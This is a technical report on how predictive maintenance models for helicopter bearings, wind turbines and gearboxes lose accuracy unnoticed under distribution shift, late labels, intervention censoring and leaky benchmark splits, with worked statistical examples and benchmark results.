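# Silent degradation of predictive maintenance models under distribution shift, and its lessons for monitoring deployed AI

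## How predictive maintenance works and what silent degradation means

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to forecast when a machine part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. Airlines, railways, trucking firms, wind farms and armed forces use it or have tried to. The forecasts come from models fitted to past data, and these models can lose accuracy when the machines, their sensors or the work they do changes. Silent degradation is a loss of this kind that produces no error message and that the model's users do not notice. Maintenance is a good place to study the problem because mechanics can usually check a forecast by taking the part apart and inspecting it, though they may not do so often.

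### One bearing, four maintenance policies

On one model of US Army helicopter, the shaft that drives the tail rotor runs through two hanger bearings, each with a single row of nine balls sealed in grease. If these bearings fail, the tail rotor stops and the pilot loses directional control. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) describes how the Army maintained and tried to monitor the bearings, drawing mostly on data from 2007 to 2011.

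Reactive maintenance means running a part until it breaks and then fixing it. Meitz, Senge and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Literature Review Framework and Open Research Challenges for Predictive Maintenance* that this can be the cheapest policy where downtime costs little, because nobody has to buy a monitoring system. It is unacceptable for a hanger bearing.

Scheduled maintenance means replacing a part at a fixed interval, whatever its condition. The Army removed helicopter hanger bearings at 2,750 flight hours, a limit based mostly on the grease rather than on wear. Engineers assumed that the grease would last five years and that a helicopter would fly at most about 2,750 hours in that time. The bearings' calculated fatigue life, which 90% of them should reach, was over 100,000 hours. So the Army was probably replacing many healthy bearings. After endurance tests, its engineers approved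 an interval of 3,250 hours.

In condition-based maintenance, mechanics change a bearing when its vibration shows that it needs changing, rather than on a fixed schedule. Predictive maintenance adds a forecast. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) defines it as predicting when a component will fail, so that the military services can replace it at the best time before then. Meitz and colleagues describe condition monitoring on its own as a snapshot of the present, which is of limited help to someone who has to order a part and book a hangar.

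In practice, the distinction between the last two is unclear. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts at least five overlapping terms used by the military services and treats them all as predictive maintenance. The Army's bearing monitor would not meet the stricter definition, because it could diagnose damage and track its trend but not predict remaining life. Engineers use a broader term, prognostics and health management (PHM), for both diagnosis and life estimation.

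### From vibration to repair

When a ball rolls over a pit in the bearing's raceway, it makes a small knock, and at constant shaft speed the knocks repeat at a fault frequency that depends on the bearing's geometry. *HUST bearing* (2023) presents a dataset of vibration recordings in which, after suitable processing, damaged bearings show clear peaks at these frequencies and healthy ones do not.

On the helicopter, an accelerometer on the bearing's bracket measures the vibration. An onboard unit, which serves 18 such sensors on this model, converts the signal into condition indicators, numbers that should change as a part wears. One of them, bearing energy, covers vibration between 100 and 1,100 hertz. It has two limits, yellow at 7 g and red at 14 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Mechanics download the values to a ground station that displays alerts and trends. The full system is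 called a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS).

A working group of engineers and program managers then discusses the alerts and decides which parts to remove early. Those parts go to a laboratory or depot for a teardown inspection, where engineers grade the hardware from Green (no maintenance needed) to Red (replace immediately). Vibration specialists compare the grade with the alert. If the two disagree, they may move the alert threshold and rerun it on stored fleet data to check that it still catches the confirmed faults without causing new false alerts elsewhere. The specialists need the teardown to learn whether an alert was right, and so whether the threshold needs correcting.

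### Thresholds and models

The 7 g limit is a fixed threshold, the simplest way to turn an indicator into an alarm. It is easy to understand and check. But the same limit applies to every aircraft, so one that has always run a little rough sits closer to it than the others, even if it has no fault.

A model of normal behaviour accounts for a machine's operating conditions. *Overview of normal behavior modeling approaches for SCADA-based wind turbine condition monitoring* (Chesterman, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2023) reviews the method for wind turbines, whose control systems already log temperatures, wind speed and power output, typically as ten-minute averages. Engineers train a model on data from healthy operation to predict, for example, the temperature of a generator bearing from the weather and the load. They then subtract the prediction from the observed temperature and treat a large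 gap as evidence of a fault. Suppose the model predicts 70°C on a hot, windy afternoon and 40°C on a cold, calm night. A reading of 55°C would be unremarkable that afternoon but suspicious that night, and a fixed limit high enough to allow the normal afternoon temperature would miss it.

The method needs no examples of failure, which is a great advantage where failures are rare. It needs clean training data, because if a bearing was already overheating during training, the model will treat overheating as normal. It also takes time to collect enough data. Turnbull and colleagues (2022) found in *A comparative analysis on the variability of temperature thresholds through time* that two months of data were enough on average to set stable alarm thresholds for an individual turbine, but the worst case took roughly 200 to 290 days.

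A failure classifier also names the fault. It learns from past examples of each kind, which are usually few. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* (2024) uses eight cases, four of failing bearings and four of failing sensors, and keeps two for the test. The distinction matters to a technician because a failing bearing can wreck a turbine, while a failing sensor only gives wrong temperature readings.

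The most ambitious models estimate remaining useful life, the time left before a part needs maintenance. To train one, engineers need histories of parts that ran until they failed, but careful operators try to prevent such failures. Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues (2023) note in *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* that NASA's record of turbofan engine failures, one of the field's standard datasets, avoids this problem by using simulated failures. They also warn that results from simulated data do not always carry over to real machines.

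### When the data change

Write X for the inputs to a model (vibration, temperature, load) and Y for the outcome, say whether the bearing fails within the next 100 hours. The data follow a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each pattern of readings occurs. A failure predictor estimates P(Y|X), the chance of failure given a pattern. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) defines distribution shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and deployment.

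Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. A new duty cycle is the standard maintenance example. If a helicopter unit moves from short training flights to long flights with heavy loads, high loads appear far more often in the data, but a given combination of load and vibration is as dangerous as before.

This would not harm a perfect model. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) explains that it often harms real models because engineers fit them to a limited range of operation, and accuracy can fall when they have to extrapolate beyond it. Even without extrapolation, a model's average accuracy can change. For example, a model might miss 5% of faults under light loads and 30% under heavy ones. If heavy-load faults rise from 10% to 60% of all faults, the overall miss rate rises from 7.5% to 20%, even though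 the model is no worse under either load.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose a manufacturer redesigns the bearing. The old design grew noisy for weeks before it failed, but the new one runs quietly until its grease gives out and then seizes within hours. A quiet reading is now much weaker evidence that the bearing is safe. The sensor data may still look normal, so a check on the inputs alone could miss the change. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) stresses that someone then has to adapt or retrain the model, which requires fresh examples with known outcomes.

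Replacing a sensor usually changes both factors at once. If the new accelerometer reads 30% low, the whole distribution of readings moves down, and each reading now corresponds to a more damaged bearing than before. A bearing that vibrates at 9 g, well past the yellow limit, reads as 6.3 g and raises no alert. Hurtado and colleagues call it domain drift when a change in the inputs also alters their relation to the outcome. They add that shifts can be abrupt or gradual, permanent or temporary, and that some recur with the seasons.

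Terminology varies. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), for instance, uses "concept drift" more loosely than it is defined above, listing new operating regimes and worn sensors among its causes.

Not every shift harms a model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, and criticizes drift detectors (statistical tests for changes in data or in a model's errors) that raise alarms over both. Sources differ on how common harmful shifts are in industry. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) holds that models trained once on fixed data are unsuitable for long-term industrial monitoring. But *Condition monitoring and failure diagnosis for wind turbines* (Chesterman, 2024), which used temperature models on three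 operating wind farms, reported little evidence of drift over time and limited evidence that the models needed retraining after a component replacement. These findings may not apply to helicopters or factories, but they are a reason not to assume that a model has decayed merely because it is old.

### Labels, recall and precision

Checking whether a model has decayed requires labels, which are records of whether each part was actually failing. Repair records are an obvious source of labels, but they are often unreliable. Army mechanics had to pick a failure code from a long list for every part they removed, and Prinzinger and Rickmeyer report that they sometimes chose whichever code was quickest. Of the reasons logged for removing hanger bearings in 2010, 23% were "bearing or bushing failure", 12% were "inspection required before use" and 4% were "serviceable, no defect". A teardown, in which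 the part is taken apart and inspected, gives a far better label. Without one, replacing a part after an alarm can destroy the evidence of whether the alarm was correct, a problem this report calls censoring by intervention.

Recall is the share of real failures that the system predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were right. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer give indicator values for 22 hanger bearings, some from test stands and some from aircraft. Engineers had confirmed three as Red (bad) and 19 as Green (healthy). With an alarm at 7 g of bearing energy, recall and precision are both 100%. At 14 g, recall drops to one in three, because two of the Red bearings, which researchers had corroded with salt water, measured only 10.8 and 12.4 g. With an alarm at 40, a second indicator, dual-band energy, flags all three Red bearings and one Green one, so recall is 100% and precision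 is 75%.

In the fleet, however, the Army tore down eight hanger bearings between 2009 and 2011 after the system had flagged them for suspected damage, and seven were healthy, a precision of one in eight. This does not contradict the clean separation by bearing energy alone, because any of five indicators can raise an alert on this bearing, but it is closer to what mechanics experienced. Recall in the fleet cannot be calculated from these eight, because it also depends on the bearings that raised no alarm. For data on those bearings, the Army had a separate program in which inspectors on the overhaul line recorded every fault they found, flagged or not, but it did not include hanger bearings until March 2011.

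Three faulty bearings are also a very small sample. The Army wanted 90% confidence that an indicator classifies at least 90% of parts correctly. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of n correct results in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 10% once n reaches ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or about 22. So the standard calls for testing 22 faulty bearings with no misses for each way the bearing can fail. For a part that rarely fails, collecting that many requires either years of service or a test stand.

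### What people call degradation

People who say a maintenance model "degraded" may mean any of four things. The cases in later sections are sorted by these meanings, and some fit more than one.

A model has degraded in the strict sense only if someone measured its recall, precision or forecast error early on, measured it again later in a comparable way, and got a worse result. Both measurements require trustworthy labels.

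A blind spot is a type of fault that the system could not detect even when it was new. For example, a vibration monitor will always miss a crack that does not change the vibration at any accelerometer. After an accident, a blind spot is easy to confuse with degradation, because in both cases a part broke and no alarm came. The difference is whether the system would have caught the same fault on the day it was installed. The two also need different remedies, because retraining cannot recover a signal that the sensors never picked up.

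Frequent false alarms are a failure of precision, and they too can be present from the start. An earlier vibration analyzer on the same Army helicopter produced thousands of them. The problem is obvious at first, but *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* warns that technicians may come to distrust a diagnostic system or mistake a serious fault for a sensor fault. If nobody believes the alarms, the machine is about as poorly protected as it would be without them.

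Sometimes nobody measures a model's performance at all. In 2021, the Inspector General's staff set out to learn whether predictive maintenance had met its cost and availability goals, but changed the question when they found that the services had not fully implemented it on any weapon system. They also found that the Department had no standard way to identify which parts mechanics had removed because of a forecast, information needed to compute even precision. Six months later, GAO similarly found that officials could cite successes but the services generally lacked metrics to evaluate the results. Without such measurements, users cannot tell whether a model is excellent, was useless from the start, or has degraded.

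## Theory: why a failure predictor can get worse without anyone noticing

Even operators who track a model's results may not notice that it has got worse. They see few failures and learn many outcomes late. In other cases, they repair a part and so can't learn whether it would have failed. A worn part can also change the sensor data much as a new sensor would, which makes the cause of a change hard to identify.

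### Too few failures to count

Suppose 20 gearboxes in a fleet of 1,000 would fail each year if nobody stepped in. A model with a recall of 0.9 predicts 18 of these failures and misses two. If recall falls to 0.6, it misses eight. Operators can overlook this fourfold increase in breakdowns because breakdowns come irregularly.

If gearboxes fail independently and at a steady rate, the number of misses in any period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k misses is

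P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

The expected number of misses in one quarter is 0.5 for the good model and 2 for the degraded one. The chance of no misses is 61% with the good model and 14% with the degraded one. The chance of exactly one miss is 30% with the good model and 27% with the degraded one, so a single miss does little to distinguish them. An operator who raised an alert at two or more misses would detect the degradation in 59% of quarters, but would also have a 9% chance of a false alert in each quarter when the model was good, or about 31% over a year.

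A full year of data is more useful. An alert at six misses detects the drop in recall about 81% of the time, with about a 1.7% chance of a false alert. This assumes that recall dropped all at once on the first day. If it fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.6 over the year, the expected number of misses would be five, and the alert would go off only 38% of the time. An operator with 100 gearboxes would need ten years to collect the same evidence.

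The number of misses also depends on how many machines fail, not only on how well the model works. If 80 gearboxes a year start to fail and recall stays at 0.9, there are again eight misses. Precision also depends on the failure rate. If 1% of healthy gearboxes raise a false alarm, the same model has a precision of about 65% with 20 failures a year and 79% with 40. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) therefore recommends monitoring recall and specificity (the share of healthy cases that raise no alarm), which don't change merely because failures become more common. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide because, with 20 failures a year, it drops only from 98.8% to 98.2% when recall falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

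Recall is undefined for any period without failures, which in this fleet is about 68% of weeks. Prati and de Faria point out that monitoring software often fills in the resulting 0/0 as 0 or 1, which puts artificial steps in the chart. They would rather report no value.

Shorter training windows make the shortage worse. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a deployed system for predicting graphics processor failures. Engineers retrain it on the latest 100 days of data, using 80 days for training and 20 for validation. That may be sensible in a large computing cluster, but in the gearbox fleet, 100 days would contain five or six failures and the validation period about one.

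### Labels that arrive late

An analyst must wait six months to confirm a forecast that a gearbox will survive that long, but a failure settles the question immediately. If the analyst checks the forecasts after ten weeks and uses only the settled cases, all of them are failures, so every alarm among them was right and precision is 100%, however bad the model is.

Prati and de Faria propose an interim estimate that counts each case whose outcome is not yet known at the probability the model gave it, then replaces that probability with the true label when it arrives. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the parts given a 30% risk should fail. In their experiments, the estimate recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity.

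Late labels also delay any alert that depends on them. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a classifier that handles 300 cases a day while its precision slides from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor raises an alert once precision falls more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alert came soon after the decline began, and with labels a week late, it lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which the paper describes as realistic for its mental-health setting, no alert came during the simulated period.

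Maintenance crews see a breakdown when it happens, so delay affects estimates of precision more than counts of misses. But they often have to guess when a fault began. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that operators may mark a machine as faulty only once they can measure the effects themselves, or at the next inspection. A correct early alarm is then counted as false.

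Hamaide, Joassin and colleagues (2022), in *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance*, faced this problem with a rotating condenser in a particle accelerator. They did not know when each machine had begun to fail, so for their two-class model they labelled a fixed period before each failure as faulty, trying lengths from 3 to 10 days. They counted any alarm more than 15 days before a failure as a false positive. This rule is reasonable because replacing a machine very early wastes useful life, but a model that improved enough to give three weeks' warning would score worse under it.

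### Repairs that erase the outcome

Suppose the model raises 100 alarms in a year and crews replace all 100 gearboxes. The operating record would show 100 alarms, 100 replacements and no failures whether the model was excellent and 90 of the gearboxes were about to fail, or only five were and the operator threw away 95 good ones. Precision could be anything from 0 to 100%. Another year of the same practice would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires a separate check, such as a teardown inspection of the removed parts.

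This problem, censoring by intervention, is closely related to verification bias, which medical statisticians have long studied. In verification bias, doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that work back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

Analysts usually fill the gap with a convention. Hamaide and colleagues had 11 machines that ran to failure and 28 that crews had replaced preventively. They labelled the 28 as non-faulty for their whole lives and counted any alarm on them as false. This is fair if crews replace machines on a schedule, well before the machines wear out. Applied to the 100 gearboxes, this convention would give a precision of 0%. Fraud analysts tend to do the opposite. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), they never learn whether an account they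 blocked was fraudulent, but commonly use it as an example of fraud when they train the next model. That convention would give a precision of 100%, and both figures would be the same whatever condition the gearboxes were in.

Retraining on such records can stop a model from warning about real signs of failure. Suppose that before the model went into service, 50 gearboxes vibrated strongly and 40 of them failed, a risk of 80%. Afterwards, another 100 vibrate strongly, set off alarms and are scrapped, and someone records them as healthy because they never failed. In the pooled records, the risk is now 40 in 150, or 27%. If the alarm threshold is 50%, the retrained model will no longer warn about the pattern that best predicted failure. If it were retrained on the newer records alone, it would estimate the risk as zero.

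Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this mechanism for medical risk scores in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The first model estimates E[Y|X], the chance of the outcome given the readings. A second model, fitted after doctors begin acting on the first score ρ₀, estimates E[Y|X, do(ρ₀)], the chance of the outcome given the readings and everything people did in response to the score. They use influenza vaccination as an example. A high assessed risk leads to widespread vaccination, which lowers the observed risk, so a naive update makes vaccination look unnecessary.

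Repeating the update may not fix the problem. Suppose gearboxes have an 80% risk of failure if left alone, and crews replace a fraction of them equal to the model's estimated risk. Each new model then estimates a risk of 0.8 × (1 − z), where z is the previous model's estimate. The estimates run 80%, 16%, 67%, 26%, and eventually settle at 44%. If crews instead replace every gearbox above a 50% threshold and none below it, the estimate alternates between 80% and zero indefinitely, and failures return every other round. Liley and colleagues prove that estimates can either converge or keep oscillating when interventions vary smoothly with the estimated risk. They also construct a case in which a better method of fitting the model leads to worse performance in use. Their proofs assume that each new model is trained only on the latest round of data. Keeping older records softens the effect, as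 in the example above that gave 27%, but those records count for less as new ones accumulate.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general name for predictions that change their own outcomes. According to the paper, when analysts ignore this effect, it looks like ordinary distribution shift, and they routinely respond by retraining. The paper also identifies conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable point, where the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. But a stable model may not be useful for maintenance. The 44% accurately forecasts the share of gearboxes that will fail given how crews respond to the prediction, but it is the wrong answer for a mechanic who wants to know what happens if the gearbox stays in.

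Reliability statisticians described this problem before machine learning researchers did. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) gives each part two potential times, W₁ when it would fail and W₂ when a crew would replace it. Analysts observe only the earlier time and which of the two it was. They need the distribution of W₁, but they cannot recover it from those observations alone. They can if W₁ and W₂ are independent, which is plausible when crews replace everything on a fixed date. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) treats that case with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each part as at risk until the day it leaves service. Dropping the parts that had not failed would make lifetimes look too short, so crews would replace parts too often.

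Assuming independence makes no sense when a crew replaces a part because of an alarm, since the crew acted on information about the part's condition. The 2007 review describes an alternative assumption called random signs censoring, under which the chance of catching a part before it fails does not depend on when it would have failed. The times of the failures that still occur are then a representative sample of all failure times. This assumption would be false for a model that catches slow wear but misses the bearings that seize early.

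A more direct solution is to keep some cases free of the model's influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires current data on what happens without the model. An operator could collect such data by ignoring a few alarms at random on cheap, redundant equipment, but not on safety-critical parts such as helicopter bearings. Sometimes operators can test the equipment instead, as in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, where operators of graphics processors follow up alerts with diagnostics, stress tests and manual inspection.

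### Wear looks like drift

If a gearbox starts to run five degrees hotter, its bearing may be wearing out, a technician may have fitted a new sensor, or the operator may have given it heavier work. A worn bearing calls for repair, a new sensor for recalibration, and heavier work for no action. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) lists deteriorating equipment among the causes of concept drift, so the fault that a maintenance model is supposed to find may itself count as drift. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls this "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and describes it as inherent wherever drift and anomalies coexist.

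*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) reports a real example in data from 45 ship motors. A model of normal behaviour predicted the temperature of each motor's windings. On several ships the gap between the observed and predicted temperature shifted abruptly, in one case from around zero to around −7 degrees, because maintenance work had changed how the motors were cooled.

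A shift in that direction hides faults. If the alarm limit were +10 degrees, a motor would now have to overheat by 17 degrees to trigger the alarm. Tveten and Stakkeland call this "blinding". Less effective cooling would push the gap the other way and cause false alarms, which people would notice.

Their remedy is to estimate the offset and remove it, without retraining the whole model. To distinguish faults from drifts, they assume that faults are large rises in temperature within a few hours, while drifts are smaller changes that go in either direction and last more than a day. In tests on real data with added simulated overheating, the method gave early warnings during and after drifts. The assumption suits sudden overheating, but a bearing that wears out over several months fits the definition of drift.

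Other adaptive methods carry the same risk. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) proposes an alarm threshold that adapts to gradual changes in the anomaly score but not to large jumps. A simpler detector of this type might compare a bearing's current temperature with a running average that has a memory of about 30 days. If wear adds 0.1 degrees a day, the average trails the true temperature by about 0.1 × 30 = 3 degrees. An alarm set at 10 degrees above the average never sounds, even though after 200 days the bearing is 20 degrees hotter than when it was new.

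*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) instead recommends suspending anomaly decisions when the operating regime changes, retraining on data from the new normal conditions, and then resuming. This works if somebody knows that the new conditions are normal. If the change was damage, the detector is off while the damage begins and, after retraining, treats it as healthy.

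Models still need updating, since the ship motors show that an outdated baseline can cause problems. But the decision to adapt should rest on evidence besides the sensor data, such as a log entry that a technician changed the cooling that day. Such entries are not always available. Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021), in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, found that drifts were less clear in real turbines than in artificial datasets, and proposed a method for labelling them over a turbine's lifetime.

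### What sensor data alone cannot settle

Drift detectors that track a model's errors need quick feedback on its predictions, as Bayram and colleagues note, and those that watch only the inputs also react to harmless changes. In general, no method can measure a model's performance from the inputs alone.

A simplified example shows why. Each of the 1,000 gearboxes has a single vibration reading, strong or weak. The model flags the strong ones, and every outcome eventually becomes known. Last year, 50 gearboxes had strong readings, of which 18 failed, and 950 had weak readings, of which two failed. Recall was 0.9 and precision was 36%. This year the readings again split 50 to 950. In one scenario, nothing else has changed. In another, a redesigned bearing often fails without vibrating first, so 12 gearboxes in the strong group fail and eight in the weak group. Recall is then 0.6 and precision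 is 24%.

P(X) is the same in both worlds, and only P(Y|X) differs. The model computes its alarms and confidence scores from X, so their distributions are the same too. Any test that uses only X, the alarms and the scores is therefore equally likely to raise an alert in either world, no matter how the test is designed or how much of this data it has.

Suppose an analyst has perfect knowledge of the old joint distribution of inputs and outcomes and of the new distribution of inputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, without further assumptions about the model, the analyst can determine its new accuracy if and only if assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs.

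Different assumptions give different answers from the same readings. Say that next year 100 gearboxes read strong instead of 50.

| What the analyst assumes | Failures | Predicted | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading is as dangerous as before | 38 | 36 | 2 | 36% |
| Failing and healthy gearboxes each vibrate as before, but more are failing | 78 | 70 | 8 | 70% |
| A new sensor makes 50 healthy gearboxes read strong | 20 | 18 | 2 | 18% |

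In the first row, the analyst assumes covariate shift, keeps the old failure rates of 18 in 50 and 2 in 950, and applies them to the new numbers of strong and weak readings. This also requires the new readings to fall within the range of the old ones, because the old data give no failure rate for readings that never occurred. In the second row, the analyst assumes label shift, in which P(X|Y) stays fixed and only the overall failure rate changes, and works out what failure rate would produce 100 strong readings. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, where a method that is right under one of these assumptions must be wrong under the other. In the third row, neither assumption holds, and the analyst needs to know about the sensor.

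Some options are less restrictive. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that the new distribution can be identifiable when inputs and labels shift together, if the shift involves only some of the input variables and meets certain technical conditions. Another option is to assume that the model's own probabilities are still correct. In the gearbox example, these would be 36% for a strong reading and about 0.2% for a weak one, which give an estimated recall of 0.9 in both worlds. That estimate is right in the first world but badly wrong in the second. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), such confidence-based estimates are typically too high under concept drift, because drift destroys the calibration they depend on.

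The data used for the estimate cannot show how far any of these assumptions is from the truth. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about a related problem. The assumptions may still hold well enough in practice. Garg and colleagues then proposed a confidence-based method that estimated accuracy two to four times better than earlier methods on mostly image benchmarks. They could check this because the benchmarks included labels for the shifted data.

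## Experiments on test rigs and on historical failure records

A model that performs much worse in service than in its trial may have decayed, or its trial score may have been too high from the start. Experiments can help tell these explanations apart because the researchers know which parts were damaged or later failed. They get this data from test rigs, where they damage bearings on purpose, and from data-centre logs of disks and computing jobs that failed in ordinary use.

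### The same bearing in training and test

The most widely used bearing data come from a rig at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Engineers used electrical discharges to cut pits 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch wide into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They recorded each bearing's vibration for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads. Each combination of pit size and damaged part used a different bearing, and the rig had only one pair of healthy bearings.

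Many researchers cut these recordings into short segments and divide the segments at random between training and test data. A test segment may then come from the same ten seconds of recording as the training segments on either side of it. Others divide the recordings by load, for example training at one horsepower and testing at two and three, which resembles a test of a new duty cycle. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022) point out in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* that the same physical bearings still appear in both the training and test data when the recordings are divided this way.

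Every bearing has quirks, so if only one bearing in the data has a small inner-ring pit, a model can learn that bearing's quirks and answer "inner ring" at any load, without learning anything about inner-ring damage in general. This flaw is called data leakage, in which the way data is collected, split or processed creates a link between inputs and answers that does not exist in the wider world. Splitting training and test data by load is fair only for a model that will diagnose bearings whose damage was already in its training data, and such a model has no practical use because someone has already found that damage.

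Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, demonstrate the mechanism with invented data. They simulate 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features carry information about damage, and each averages 1.5 on a faulty bearing and 0 on a healthy one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 features each mark one individual bearing, with an average of 8. The best a model can do on a new bearing is to average the three damage features, which shrinks the noise to 1/√3, and set the threshold halfway, at 0.75. Its accuracy is then

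Φ(0.75 · √3) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On fresh samples from bearings in the training data, logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, beat this ceiling. It could do so because it had learned which individual bearings were faulty, which is useless knowledge about any other bearing.

The leak could also lead a company to choose the model that is less accurate on new bearings. Logistic regression scored higher than a small decision tree on familiar bearings, but the tree was more accurate on new ones once the training data included at least four bearings.

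Leaky splits are common in published work. Vieira and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2008 to 2020 in which 40 of the 41 that used the Case Western data had designs open to this bias. In another review, only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight had split the data at random, nine by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. Sixteen of the 18 reported scores of 98% or higher. This sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, all from one journal, but it provides no evidence that the practice has ended.

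### How far scores fall on new bearings

Several groups had already re-split the data so that no bearing appeared in both the training and test sets, and saw accuracy drop from nearly 100% to between 40 and 60%. But moving a bearing into the test set takes it out of the training set, so the model trained on the new split learns from fewer bearings and may be worse for that reason alone. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test data.

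They scored the model by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that it gives a higher fault score to a randomly chosen recording with a given fault than to a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect model scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. The table gives their average AUROC over fault types for a neural network that works on the raw vibration signal.

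| Source of the data | New bearings | Training bearings, new condition | Held-back part of training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 63.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn University | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| University of Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |

The middle column is the most troubling because a careful engineer might accept that test as fair. On the Case Western data, the new condition was a new load, and the score was as inflated as if the test had reused the training recordings. On the Paderborn data, it was a new combination of speed, torque and force. On the Ottawa data, it was more severe damage, but only part of the test data came from the training bearings, which may explain the small rise.

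The Case Western result is limited because the network trained on just three recordings at a time, one for each type of fault. Each new bearing also had a different pit size, so the drop to 63% combines the effects of both changes, and the rig's design makes them hard to separate. The drop was just as bad in the Paderborn result, which avoids this problem because the damage developed during ageing tests and the researchers divided the bearings at random 20 times.

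The Case Western data also make it hard to test whether a model can tell a damaged bearing from a healthy one. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) explains that the data include only one healthy configuration, so any split of it between training and test sets causes leakage. Vieira and colleagues worked around this in a larger experiment. Whenever a bearing at one end of the motor was damaged, the bearing at the other end was healthy and had its own sensor, so they could take healthy training examples from one end and healthy test examples from the other.

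In that experiment, with 12 damaged bearings in the training data and tuned models, the best neural network reached 74.5% on new bearings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 85.1% using features that engineers had designed. The forest's result is much better than 63%, but its false alarms would still make it hard to use. With the threshold set for 90% recall, it falsely reported an inner-ring fault in 27% of the cases without one. If 20 bearings in a fleet of 1,000 had inner-ring damage, the forest would find 18 of them and raise about 265 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. This estimate is rough because the researchers scored one-second segments, and their cases without an inner-ring fault included bearings with other faults.

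Some models did perform well on new bearings. The best network on the Ottawa data scored 93.1%. At 90% recall, its false-alarm rates were between 6.5% and 9.1% for inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults, but 46% for faults in the cage that holds the balls. The variety in the data probably helped. The Ottawa rig recorded 20 bearings, each first healthy, then with a weak fault and then with a strong one. When the training data include the same bearing both healthy and damaged, a model can't tell the two states apart just by recognizing the bearing.

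Vieira and colleagues also varied the number of bearings in the training data while holding the total amount of training roughly constant. Models trained on more bearings scored better on bearings they had not seen. An operator judging a supplier's claims should therefore ask how many different bearings the training data cover, since a million segments from six bearings may be less useful than a few hundred from sixty. Factory records often identify the sensor but not the bearing, so the researchers suggest testing on sensors, or preferably whole machines, whose data the model has never used.

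Preprocessing based on the physics of bearing damage can also help. Converting the signal to an envelope spectrum, which brings out the regular knocks of a damaged bearing, raised the network's score on new Paderborn bearings from 54% to 77%, but made almost no difference in the small Case Western experiment.

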